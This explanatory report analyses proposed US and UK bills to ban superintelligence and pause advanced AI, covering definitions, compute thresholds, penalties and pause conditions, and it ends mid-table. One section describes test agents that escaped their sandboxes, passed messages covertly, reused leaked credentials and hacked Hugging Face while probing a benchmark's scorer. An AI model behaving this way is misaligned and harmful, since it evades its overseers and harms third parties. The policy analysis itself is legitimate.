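# Bills to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence on the model of nuclear non-proliferation: what they would cover and who would bear the costs

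## The proposals and the terms needed to read them

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match it across a broad range of them. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

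The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), or the Sanders-Casar bill. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, or the Sobel bill. It is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP and not from the government, and few such bills become law.

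In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a third proposal, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (the ARCH model bill), as a draft for US states. It contains no ban, but would make frontier developers (the companies training the most capable general-purpose models) pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every care.

### How developers train, measure and share a model

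Most of the systems at issue are large language models or products built from them. A large language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model text, and the model predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token"). The program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

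Developers then train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever produced the high scores. An agent is a finished model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop so that each step builds on the results of the last. Because developers don't program a model's abilities directly, they find out what it can do largely by testing it, which complicates any law that prohibits particular abilities.

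Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For ordinary language models a standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under 10^25, the threshold for an "advanced" system in the sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

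A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so a legislator can attach duties to it in advance. But it measures what goes into a model rather than the model's ability, and better data and algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. It also excludes the computing that a finished model uses each time it works on a problem, and using more of that can improve the results too.

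Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies. People usually modify these models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps to make the model better at medical questions or to stop it from refusing requests. By the formula above, fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the original training. A rule that counts only the operations a person performs will therefore miss nearly all fine-tuning, while a rule that also counts the training of the underlying model could apply to a student with one rented chip.

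### Ban, pause, licence, liability

A ban prohibits something indefinitely. Many countries, for example, have banned lead in petrol for ordinary cars. A pause stops an activity until a stated condition is met. A council might close a beach after a sewage spill and reopen it when the water tests clean. Licensing allows people to do something only after an authority has approved them, as with driving. Liability allows the activity but makes someone pay for any damage it causes. Under strict liability, that person must pay even if they were careful, as dog owners must for bites in many US states.

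The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and, after the pause, require companies that build or sell advanced AI to hold a charter, which is in effect a licence. The ARCH model bill relies on strict liability.

In practice, the categories overlap. A pause amounts to a ban if the condition for ending it is never met, and so does a licensing requirement if nobody can meet its terms. As Stan describes the bill, its pause would begin immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly a future administration hired staff and wrote regulations, and an administration that was hostile to AI, or just slow, could prolong it.

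### From an open letter to a bill

Early this century, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those who warned that self-improving AI could rapidly exceed human oversight, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute made the first widely noticed demand for a halt. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

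In October 2025 the institute organised a second appeal, this time for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted it to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The first appeal had set a fixed period, while the second targeted a class of system. Because the prohibition could be lifted, it was strictly speaking a pause on superintelligence with very demanding conditions. The Sanders-Casar bill has no such provision for lifting its central prohibition, which is therefore stricter than the one in the 2025 statement.

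Sanders had already tried to slow the industry in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Both of the Future of Life Institute's appeals appear in the bill's opening findings.

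Sanders and Casar announced the superintelligence bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its wording changed in between, so early accounts are unreliable. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance. Accounts of the pause also differ. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it would last until Congress established safety rules, but the sponsors had said that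 a new regulator would write them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The sponsors' main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was internally testing hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public products. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of what followed.

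OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sequence of events. The agents could install software through an internal package service, and by 8 July some were using that service to leave messages for one another. They also found a way to make the service pass their requests to the outside internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. By 11 July agents were using previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

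OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These figures are approximate because some traffic was missing from the data and the investigators had to use AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

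The cause was that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the software could not be exploited in the way the task required. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to compute the flags without doing the hacking, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, and the operation gained the agents nothing.

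*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the break-in and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. That is fair, even generous to OpenAI. The alarm came eleven days after the agents rebuilt their message board, but OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July were not made aware of the significance of those observations. The announcement adds that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged escapes of their own, and that all three companies had at some point promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards.

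The incident is good evidence that a leading developer lost control of agents it was testing. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents spent days attacking a third party to get around a check that did not exist, and so were still some way from outthinking humanity. The incident also bears on where a rule should apply, since the model was never on sale and a law that took effect only at public release would have missed it. The Sanders-Casar bill's prohibition extends to systems that a company deploys internally. OpenAI's response was milder than the bill. It called the episode a "warning shot", quarantined the model's weights, delayed some training runs and promised stronger monitoring, with slower growth in capabilities "when needed".

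### Who supports the American bill, who opposes it, and where it stands

Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, back the bill, as do some AI lab employees. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, named Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome on the present path. These are individual endorsements. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for more government oversight, which is much less than supporting this bill.

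Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged another objection he had heard from the technology industry and others, that a compulsory pause at home makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect whether or not one had been reached.

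President Trump, speaking at the United Nations in the week the Sanders-Casar bill was introduced, repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was winning the AI race. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He thus uses the word for all AI systems, including those the bill would not restrict.

Libertarians object to both the bill's aim and its drafting. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that the bill punishes systems for what they might do, and that today's leading models, as the sponsors themselves describe them, already have traits on its prohibited list.

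As of early December 2026, neither country has enacted a ban or pause. The Associated Press gave the Sanders-Casar bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs and could change the text. Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, will then control the agenda. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for the party's possible presidential candidates. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

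In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason reported, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the September bill.

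## What a superintelligence ban would prohibit

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The precursor ban is likely to matter first, because several of the listed traits are things models can already do.

### The two definitions of superintelligence

A system counts as superintelligence under the bill if it meets either of two tests. The performance test, as Stan describes it, is whether the system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The disempowerment test is whether it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

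The performance test doesn't specify whether to compare the system with average adults, trained professionals or the best people alive. The choice matters because a mediocre program for translating Hungarian into Portuguese outperforms the average adult, who can't do it at all, but falls well short of a professional translator.

"Most" is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks. Suppose an examiner divides mental work into ten fields, and a model beats professionals in four of them, including mathematics and programming. It is not a superintelligence by that count. Another examiner splits mathematics and programming into four fields each, and the model beats professionals in all eight. The same model now wins in ten of sixteen fields and counts as a superintelligence.

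*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, this excludes a system that outperforms humans at all but one. The exclusion matters little because the paper's draft treaty would halt dangerous advances in capability long before anyone had to decide whether a system qualified.

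An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, includes long periods of autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Officials running the programme would also have to assess the prospect of superintelligence. A loose definition is tolerable in that bill because it mostly determines what officials study, whereas in the Sanders-Casar bill the definition helps determine who has committed a crime.

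The disempowerment test concerns ability, so a system could fail it even if it had done no harm and nobody intended any. The system must be able both to plan and to act, so a model that could write an excellent plan for seizing power but had no means of carrying it out would seem to be lawful. Those means depend partly on what people connect to the model. The same model might be lawful on an isolated machine but become unlawful once somebody adds internet access, a bank account and a few thousand copies working in parallel. Nobody can directly test whether a system could seize power, so a prosecutor would have to infer this from tests of component abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning.

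### How the introduced bill differs from the first summary

The bill the sponsors introduced on 23 September differs from their 3 September summary, issued by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, on nearly every element of the prohibition.

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | exceed human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | most domains or tasks |
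| Threat to humanity | able to plan and execute its disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | able to plan and execute its destruction or disempowerment |
| Precursors | no mention | six characteristics, any one of which makes a system unlawful |

The first two changes narrow the ban. The summary's performance test covered AGI. If that test had been law, OpenAI's president would have come close to admitting a violation by saying that Astra might qualify as AGI. Under the introduced text, a prosecutor would have to show that the model was better than people at most things.

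The summary's definition also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level, which would have mattered for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune them. Neither Stan's paraphrase of the introduced definition nor the one in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions modifiable systems.

The introduced bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary did, but its addition of precursors probably widens the proposal's reach overall. Under the summary, a new federal agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. The bill lists the ability to hack into computers among the traits that make a system unlawful. A developer whose model could hack would therefore have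 faced supervised repairs under the summary but could face prosecution under the bill. However, the summary ran to barely a page and may simply have left the precursors out.

### The precursor characteristics

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five, which are the ability to:

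- "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which in this field means helping people get further than they could without the system
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

These traits make superintelligence more likely in different ways. A system that speeds up AI research could help build its successor, and one that can modify its own functions might improve itself directly. Deception and hacking would help a system escape control. Weapons uplift fits the definition least well, since a system that helps someone make nerve gas is dangerous without being on the way to superintelligence. Including it makes sense if the worry is disempowerment rather than general intelligence.

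Two of the traits, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions, could also be read very broadly. Poker programs, which have beaten professional players since the 2010s, deceive humans when they bluff. Many current AI agents write notes or small tools that change how they behave later, which arguably modifies their own functions. A court might read both phrases more narrowly in a law about superintelligence, but the word "capacity" would not help a defendant much, because it covers what a system can do as well as what it habitually does.

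### The forbidden acts, the guilty mind and the penalties

According to Reason, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one listed trait, and deployment includes internal as well as external use. The ban on development would apply to companies and their engineers, and the ban on funding would apply to investors and possibly to a charity or university that pays for the work. The ban on deployment would apply to a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The ban on possession is the broadest because it requires no activity, and would apply to people who had merely downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait.

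A ban on possession would also create a problem for careful developers, because companies often find out what a model can do only after training it. A company that discovered a listed trait in testing would already possess an unlawful system, even if it had no plan to use it. The September summary provides for supervised removal, which may be what the sponsors would want in that case. A grace period for companies that report the discovery and lock the model away would make the ban easier to comply with.

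The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It could therefore be enough for a prosecutor to prove that an executive went ahead with a training run knowing it was quite likely to produce a model that could hack, even if the executive didn't want such a model.

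There is a good argument for the bill's recklessness standard, which Reason counts as a fault. Hardly anyone sets out to build a deceptive model, so a law that punished only intentional violations would rarely apply. A law that punished only knowing violations would reward companies for not testing. Under a recklessness standard, declining to test for a well-known danger is evidence of disregarding it. The remaining weakness is that thorough testing creates a written record that prosecutors can use, so the companies that test most would produce the most evidence against themselves.

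Cappelletti reports prison terms of up to 20 years "in some cases". Under the sponsors' September summary, the penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, so a company that tried and failed to build superintelligence would also be liable. The sponsors compared the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

For companies, the September summary specified the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution. Dissolving a company normally involves selling its assets to pay its creditors. An AI developer's most valuable asset might be its model, which nobody could lawfully buy if possession were a crime. Under the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so creditors would presumably be left with the company's buildings, chips and any lawful products.

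### The British bill

The Sobel bill aims to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted the bill for Sobel to introduce. Parliament can forbid conduct in Britain and make British citizens and companies answerable for some of what they do abroad, but it has no practical means of stopping an American company from training a model in Texas. A British ban could still reach at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

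The main obstacle to a private member's bill is a lack of parliamentary time, as Pinsent Masons notes. The House of Commons normally gives such bills thirteen Fridays in a session, and an opponent can often defeat one by talking until the time runs out. A private member's bill therefore needs the government's help, or at least its tolerance. The government has refused to adopt a ban despite a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, about a twentieth of Parliament, so the Sobel bill matters mainly as a way to press ministers to act.

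ControlAI and Sobel face the same drafting problem as the American sponsors. Vagueness in a criminal prohibition tends to favour the defendant in both British and American courts.

### Four systems under the American definitions

A current frontier model such as OpenAI's Astra would probably beat an average adult at a large share of written tasks. Against a specialist in each field, its results would be mixed, and whether it won in "most" fields would depend on which ones the examiner listed. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it met the performance test. The disempowerment test looks even harder to meet, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but gained nothing from the attack. There is little room for dispute about the hacking precursor, and the main evidence would be OpenAI's own published account of the incident.

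A protein-design model, which proposes new proteins with a chosen shape or function, may do that one job better than any human chemist. It still falls far short of the performance test because it can't do other kinds of work, and it can't plan or carry out anything. But it could count as providing uplift for a biological or chemical weapon, because some of the deadliest known poisons, including ricin and botulinum toxin, are proteins, and a tool that designs useful proteins may also help someone design harmful ones.

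The bill would ban the protein model if every listed trait automatically makes a system a precursor, as Reason assumes, even though the model has no prospect of becoming superintelligent. The model would be lawful if the general definition also applies, so that a trait counts only when it "could lead to" superintelligence in that particular system. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", so he presumably wants the model to be lawful. Adding a sentence to the bill that exempts systems that work only in a narrow field would ensure this.

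A coding agent that speeds up AI research is the opposite case. It might write and run experimental code and summarise the results, but be useless at diplomacy or surgery. Neither definition of superintelligence covers it, but the research precursor seems to describe it exactly. The only real dispute is how much help counts as automating or greatly accelerating research.

Finally, a hypothetical system that outperforms every expert in every field would be superintelligence on any reading of the definition. It would be unlawful even if it only answered questions and even if its developers had strong evidence that it was safe. This is the system the sponsors most want to prevent, but a prohibition on its own would be least useful here. By the time a regulator had shown that such a system existed, it might already be able to resist or evade enforcement, and its developer would have passed through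 several of the precursor stages.

### Whether existing models already automate AI research

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, which is directly relevant to the coding agent. According to Reason, the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a way to check the result) about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

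The estimate is consistent with AI having made progress anywhere from about a third faster to twice as fast, assuming the causes of the increase simply add together. If the earlier rate of improvement is 1 and the new rate is 2, and AI accounted for all of the increase, the rate without it would have stayed at 1, so AI doubled the pace. If AI accounted for only just over half of the increase, the rate without it would have been a little under 1.5, so AI made progress about a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). A doubling would surely count as "greatly", but whether a third would is arguable. The estimate also covers only one company and one kind of task, so it may overstate the acceleration of research as a whole.

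A company could also estimate the speed-up from the share of work its agents take over. If agents did 40% of research work and the rest took people as long as before, research would go about 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). The actual speed-up would be smaller if people had to check the agents' results and redo the failures, or larger if cheap agents let researchers run experiments they would not otherwise have attempted.

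Reason argues that nobody needs to settle what "greatly" means, because the bill uses "automate" without an adverb. The sponsors' press release supports this argument. In it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, current models have two of the six prohibited traits.

A defence lawyer would reply that the bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, which means the whole process, just as automating housework means more than owning a dishwasher. On that reading, a model that monitors training runs falls outside the clause, since people still choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to build. American courts sometimes resolve a serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and a press release is weak evidence of what Congress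 meant. Another objection to the broader reading is that it would cover programs researchers have long used to search automatically for the best training settings, since these also automate part of AI research.

The whole-process reading is better, but it doesn't put the leading developers safely outside the ban. A model can "greatly accelerate" research without automating all of it, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's best models are close to that point if they haven't passed it. So Reason's central complaint, that the bill would outlaw systems in use today, is probably right about the most capable ones, and it is certainly right about hacking.

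Many of the bill's supporters don't see that as an objection, since they think current models are already too dangerous. But it makes the bill's provisions hard to reconcile, because charters would replace the pause while the precursor ban has no end date. If every leading model has at least one listed trait, the department would have very little to charter unless developers first removed those traits. It may be impossible to remove the ability to hack from a model that writes good software without making it much worse at software, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

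### Defining the danger by its result

Reason objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. A lawyer's post, *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, makes almost the opposite complaint about proposals of this kind. Many of them define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. The post argues that regulation has to work before the harm occurs, and that this definition gives a regulator nothing to act on in time. A company can always deny that its next model would end the world, and nobody could conclusively prove it wrong until the catastrophe happened.

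As the post points out, the European Union's AI Act refers to risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It does not use the word "extinction". This wording is still broad, but "reasonably foreseeable" is a familiar idea in law, and a regulator can apply it to a model before anything has gone wrong. The post also concedes that a hard limit on computing hardware is at least workable, although companies could find ways around it.

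The lawyer's objection is strongest against the bill's disempowerment test. Formally, that test concerns whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so a system can meet it before humanity loses control. But no laboratory can demonstrate that ability directly. The objection is weaker against the performance test, because an examiner can give a model tasks and score it against people, even if the choice of tasks is disputed.

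The bill best addresses this problem with its precursor list, because testers can check for specific abilities before release. To test hacking, they can give the model vulnerable software and see whether it breaks in, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped. To test weapons uplift, they can compare how far novices get in planning a dangerous experiment with and without the model, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. To test whether AI speeds up research, they can time similar projects done with and without it. None of these tests is perfect, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, but they produce evidence early enough to act on.

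Many laws prohibit earlier, more measurable steps. Most American states make it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or more, even for someone who drives perfectly. Legislators accept that this punishes some people who would have got home safely, because waiting for a crash is worse. This answers, at least in principle, Reason's complaint about punishing what a system might do.

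The comparison also shows a problem with the drafting of the Sanders-Casar bill. The alcohol rule works because it sets a numerical limit that a machine can measure, but the bill gives no number for "greatly accelerate" and no instrument can measure it. Legislators also tend to restrict a precursor with many legitimate uses rather than ban it outright. Pseudoephedrine is an ingredient of both cold medicines and methamphetamine, and American pharmacies may sell it only in limited daily amounts to buyers who show identification. The bill comes closer to banning the ability to speed up AI research outright.

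Congress could fix most of this while keeping the precursor approach. It could require the new department to set a measurable threshold for each trait, publish a test for it, and revise both as models change. Developers would then tune their models to score just under the threshold, and the department would need enough technical staff to detect this. Even so, an engineer facing a 20-year sentence should be able to find out what the thresholds are before starting a training run.

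### Casar's narrower bill

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X the day after METR's assessment appeared. Days later, he proposed his "skinny bill" on the podcast *Machine Gods* and called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress. Such a bill could drop the precursors on weapons, hacking and deception, and avoid the difficulty over protein models. It would focus on recursive self-improvement, which many researchers consider the most likely route to superintelligence.

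Casar referred to the September bill for the details, but Reason found that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The bill's closest concept is the research precursor, which covers much more, including a coding agent that accelerates AI research by helping human researchers, even though no AI system is improving itself in a loop.

According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Anthropic has warned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. If a ban applied only when no humans were involved, today's companies would probably comply, because their staff still decide what to train. A company could also easily evade the ban by having one employee approve each step without understanding it. If the law instead counted any substantial use of AI in building the next model, it would cover most of what the leading laboratories now do, and would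 be much the same as the research precursor.

A workable bill would have to fall somewhere between these. It might, for example, forbid a company from training a new model on an AI-produced design unless named researchers had reviewed the design and could explain to an inspector why they expected it to be safe. The inspector would need access to records of internal experiments, since self-improvement would happen on the developer's own machines, perhaps months before any product appeared. The September bill creates a department that could do such inspections. A version pared down enough to win Republican votes might leave out the department, and enforcement would then fall to an existing agency or to federal prosecutors, who would have to rely largely on whistleblowers.

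## What a pause would stop

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill depends on how much computing was used to train a system, whereas the precursor ban depends on what the system can do. Because the threshold is 10^25 training operations, the bill would not pause all AI development. ESM3, one of the largest biology models when EvolutionaryScale released it in 2024, took about a tenth of that amount, and a program that reads X-rays usually takes far less. The summary of 3 September had given no figure, which encouraged some alarm. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a widely viewed post that wrongly said, "All AI development in the United States will be paused."

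### When the pause would begin and end

The pause would start at once, so a developer halfway through a training run would have to stop. It would lose little work, because developers routinely save copies of a model's parameters during training.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had earlier used a looser condition, that the regulator be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. The difference could matter because an agency can be up and running with a third of its posts empty, while almost no federal agency is ever literally fully staffed. But a court would probably count the department as fully staffed once it had its leaders and most of its employees.

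Staffing the AI department would require the president to nominate a secretary, the Senate to confirm the nominee and Congress to fund salaries. Any of them could leave the department short-staffed. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022, and more than 3,000 cases piled up. A vacancy of that length at the AI department could keep the country's largest training runs on hold for five years.

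Courts could only partly help. American law lets a company ask a judge to order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Developers could therefore sue a department that had staff but refused to write rules, but no judge could order the Senate to confirm a secretary.

The end condition could also be too easy to meet. An administration that disliked the pause could hire a few dozen people, declare the department fully staffed and publish a few pages of clear but undemanding rules. AI companies would have good reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, and the people most afraid of AI would have some reason to keep it understaffed so that the pause continues. This is roughly the reverse of the positions the two groups normally take.

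Neither part of the condition depends on whether anyone has learned to control advanced AI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the bill's permanent ban. But he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). His condition fits the purpose of a pause better, but it is harder to check than the number of employees in a department, because someone would have to judge when the ideas were good enough.

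Congress could instead set an end date, say two years after enactment, and let the department extend the pause for six months at a time if it published its reasons. The pause would then end, rather than continue, if the department did nothing. People who think the next generation of models might be catastrophic would reject this, since they would rather have a slow government delay useful products than let a dangerous one through by default. People who think the danger is remote would prefer the end date.

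### Charters, plans and approvals

According to Stan, once the pause ended, companies could build or sell advanced AI only under a charter. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would also have to require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Similarly, American drug companies submit plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new drug on people and need its approval before selling it. The charter requirement is closer to the one in banking, where a national bank needs a federal charter to do business.

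A department could refuse to approve a model it found faulty and leave the company's other models on sale. Withdrawing the company's charter would end all of the company's work on advanced AI.

Between submitting a plan and receiving final approval, a developer would train the model and use it internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during that stage, and mostly with a model that OpenAI would never have submitted for final approval. The department would therefore have to control internal testing through the plan, for example by requiring isolated machines and live monitoring. To do that, it would need the power to reject a plan or impose conditions on it, not just receive it.

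Casar defended compulsory rules by saying that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right about medicines and airliners, but most software companies sell their products without seeking approval, and AI developers have so far largely done the same.

### Models already on sale

Cappelletti describes a halt to developing the most advanced systems, followed by a requirement for federal approval before deployment. By that description, a company could keep selling access to a finished model during the pause but would need a charter to continue afterwards.

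The precursor ban threatens existing models more than the pause does, because under Reason's interpretation it would immediately make the leading ones unlawful, even if the pause allowed them. The pause adds most to the bill if courts interpret the precursors narrowly, or for large models with none of the listed traits.

It is less clear what a developer could do to a model it has already sold. Companies keep training their products after release, to correct faults as well as to add abilities. If the count includes all the computing that has ever gone into a model, any further training of a model above the threshold is development of an advanced system, even a brief round to stop it giving out instructions for making a poison. The developer could still put a filter in front of the model without changing its parameters, but filters are often easier to get around than training.

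An exemption for safety repairs would solve this problem, but a company could describe much of its ordinary product development as repair, because training that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful. The exemption would work better with a limit on computation, perhaps 1% of the operations in the original training.

### Which models are above the line

The approximation for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows roughly where 10^25 falls. Meta published the sizes of two models it released in 2024, both well behind today's best. One had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

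6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The other had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model is below the threshold, and the larger one is at nearly four times that level. Meta could have pushed the smaller model past the threshold without adding parameters, by training it on about 24 trillion tokens.

For "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, the formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's published tests, it matched or beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on most measures, with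 less than a tenth of the training computation. A pause at 10^25 operations would have stopped Meta's model but allowed DeepSeek's.

### What the computing costs

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the number of chip-hours. The table uses a rent of $3 per chip-hour, within the range cloud companies have charged in recent years for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

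| Training operations | Chip-hours | Rent at $3 an hour | Time on 10,000 chips |
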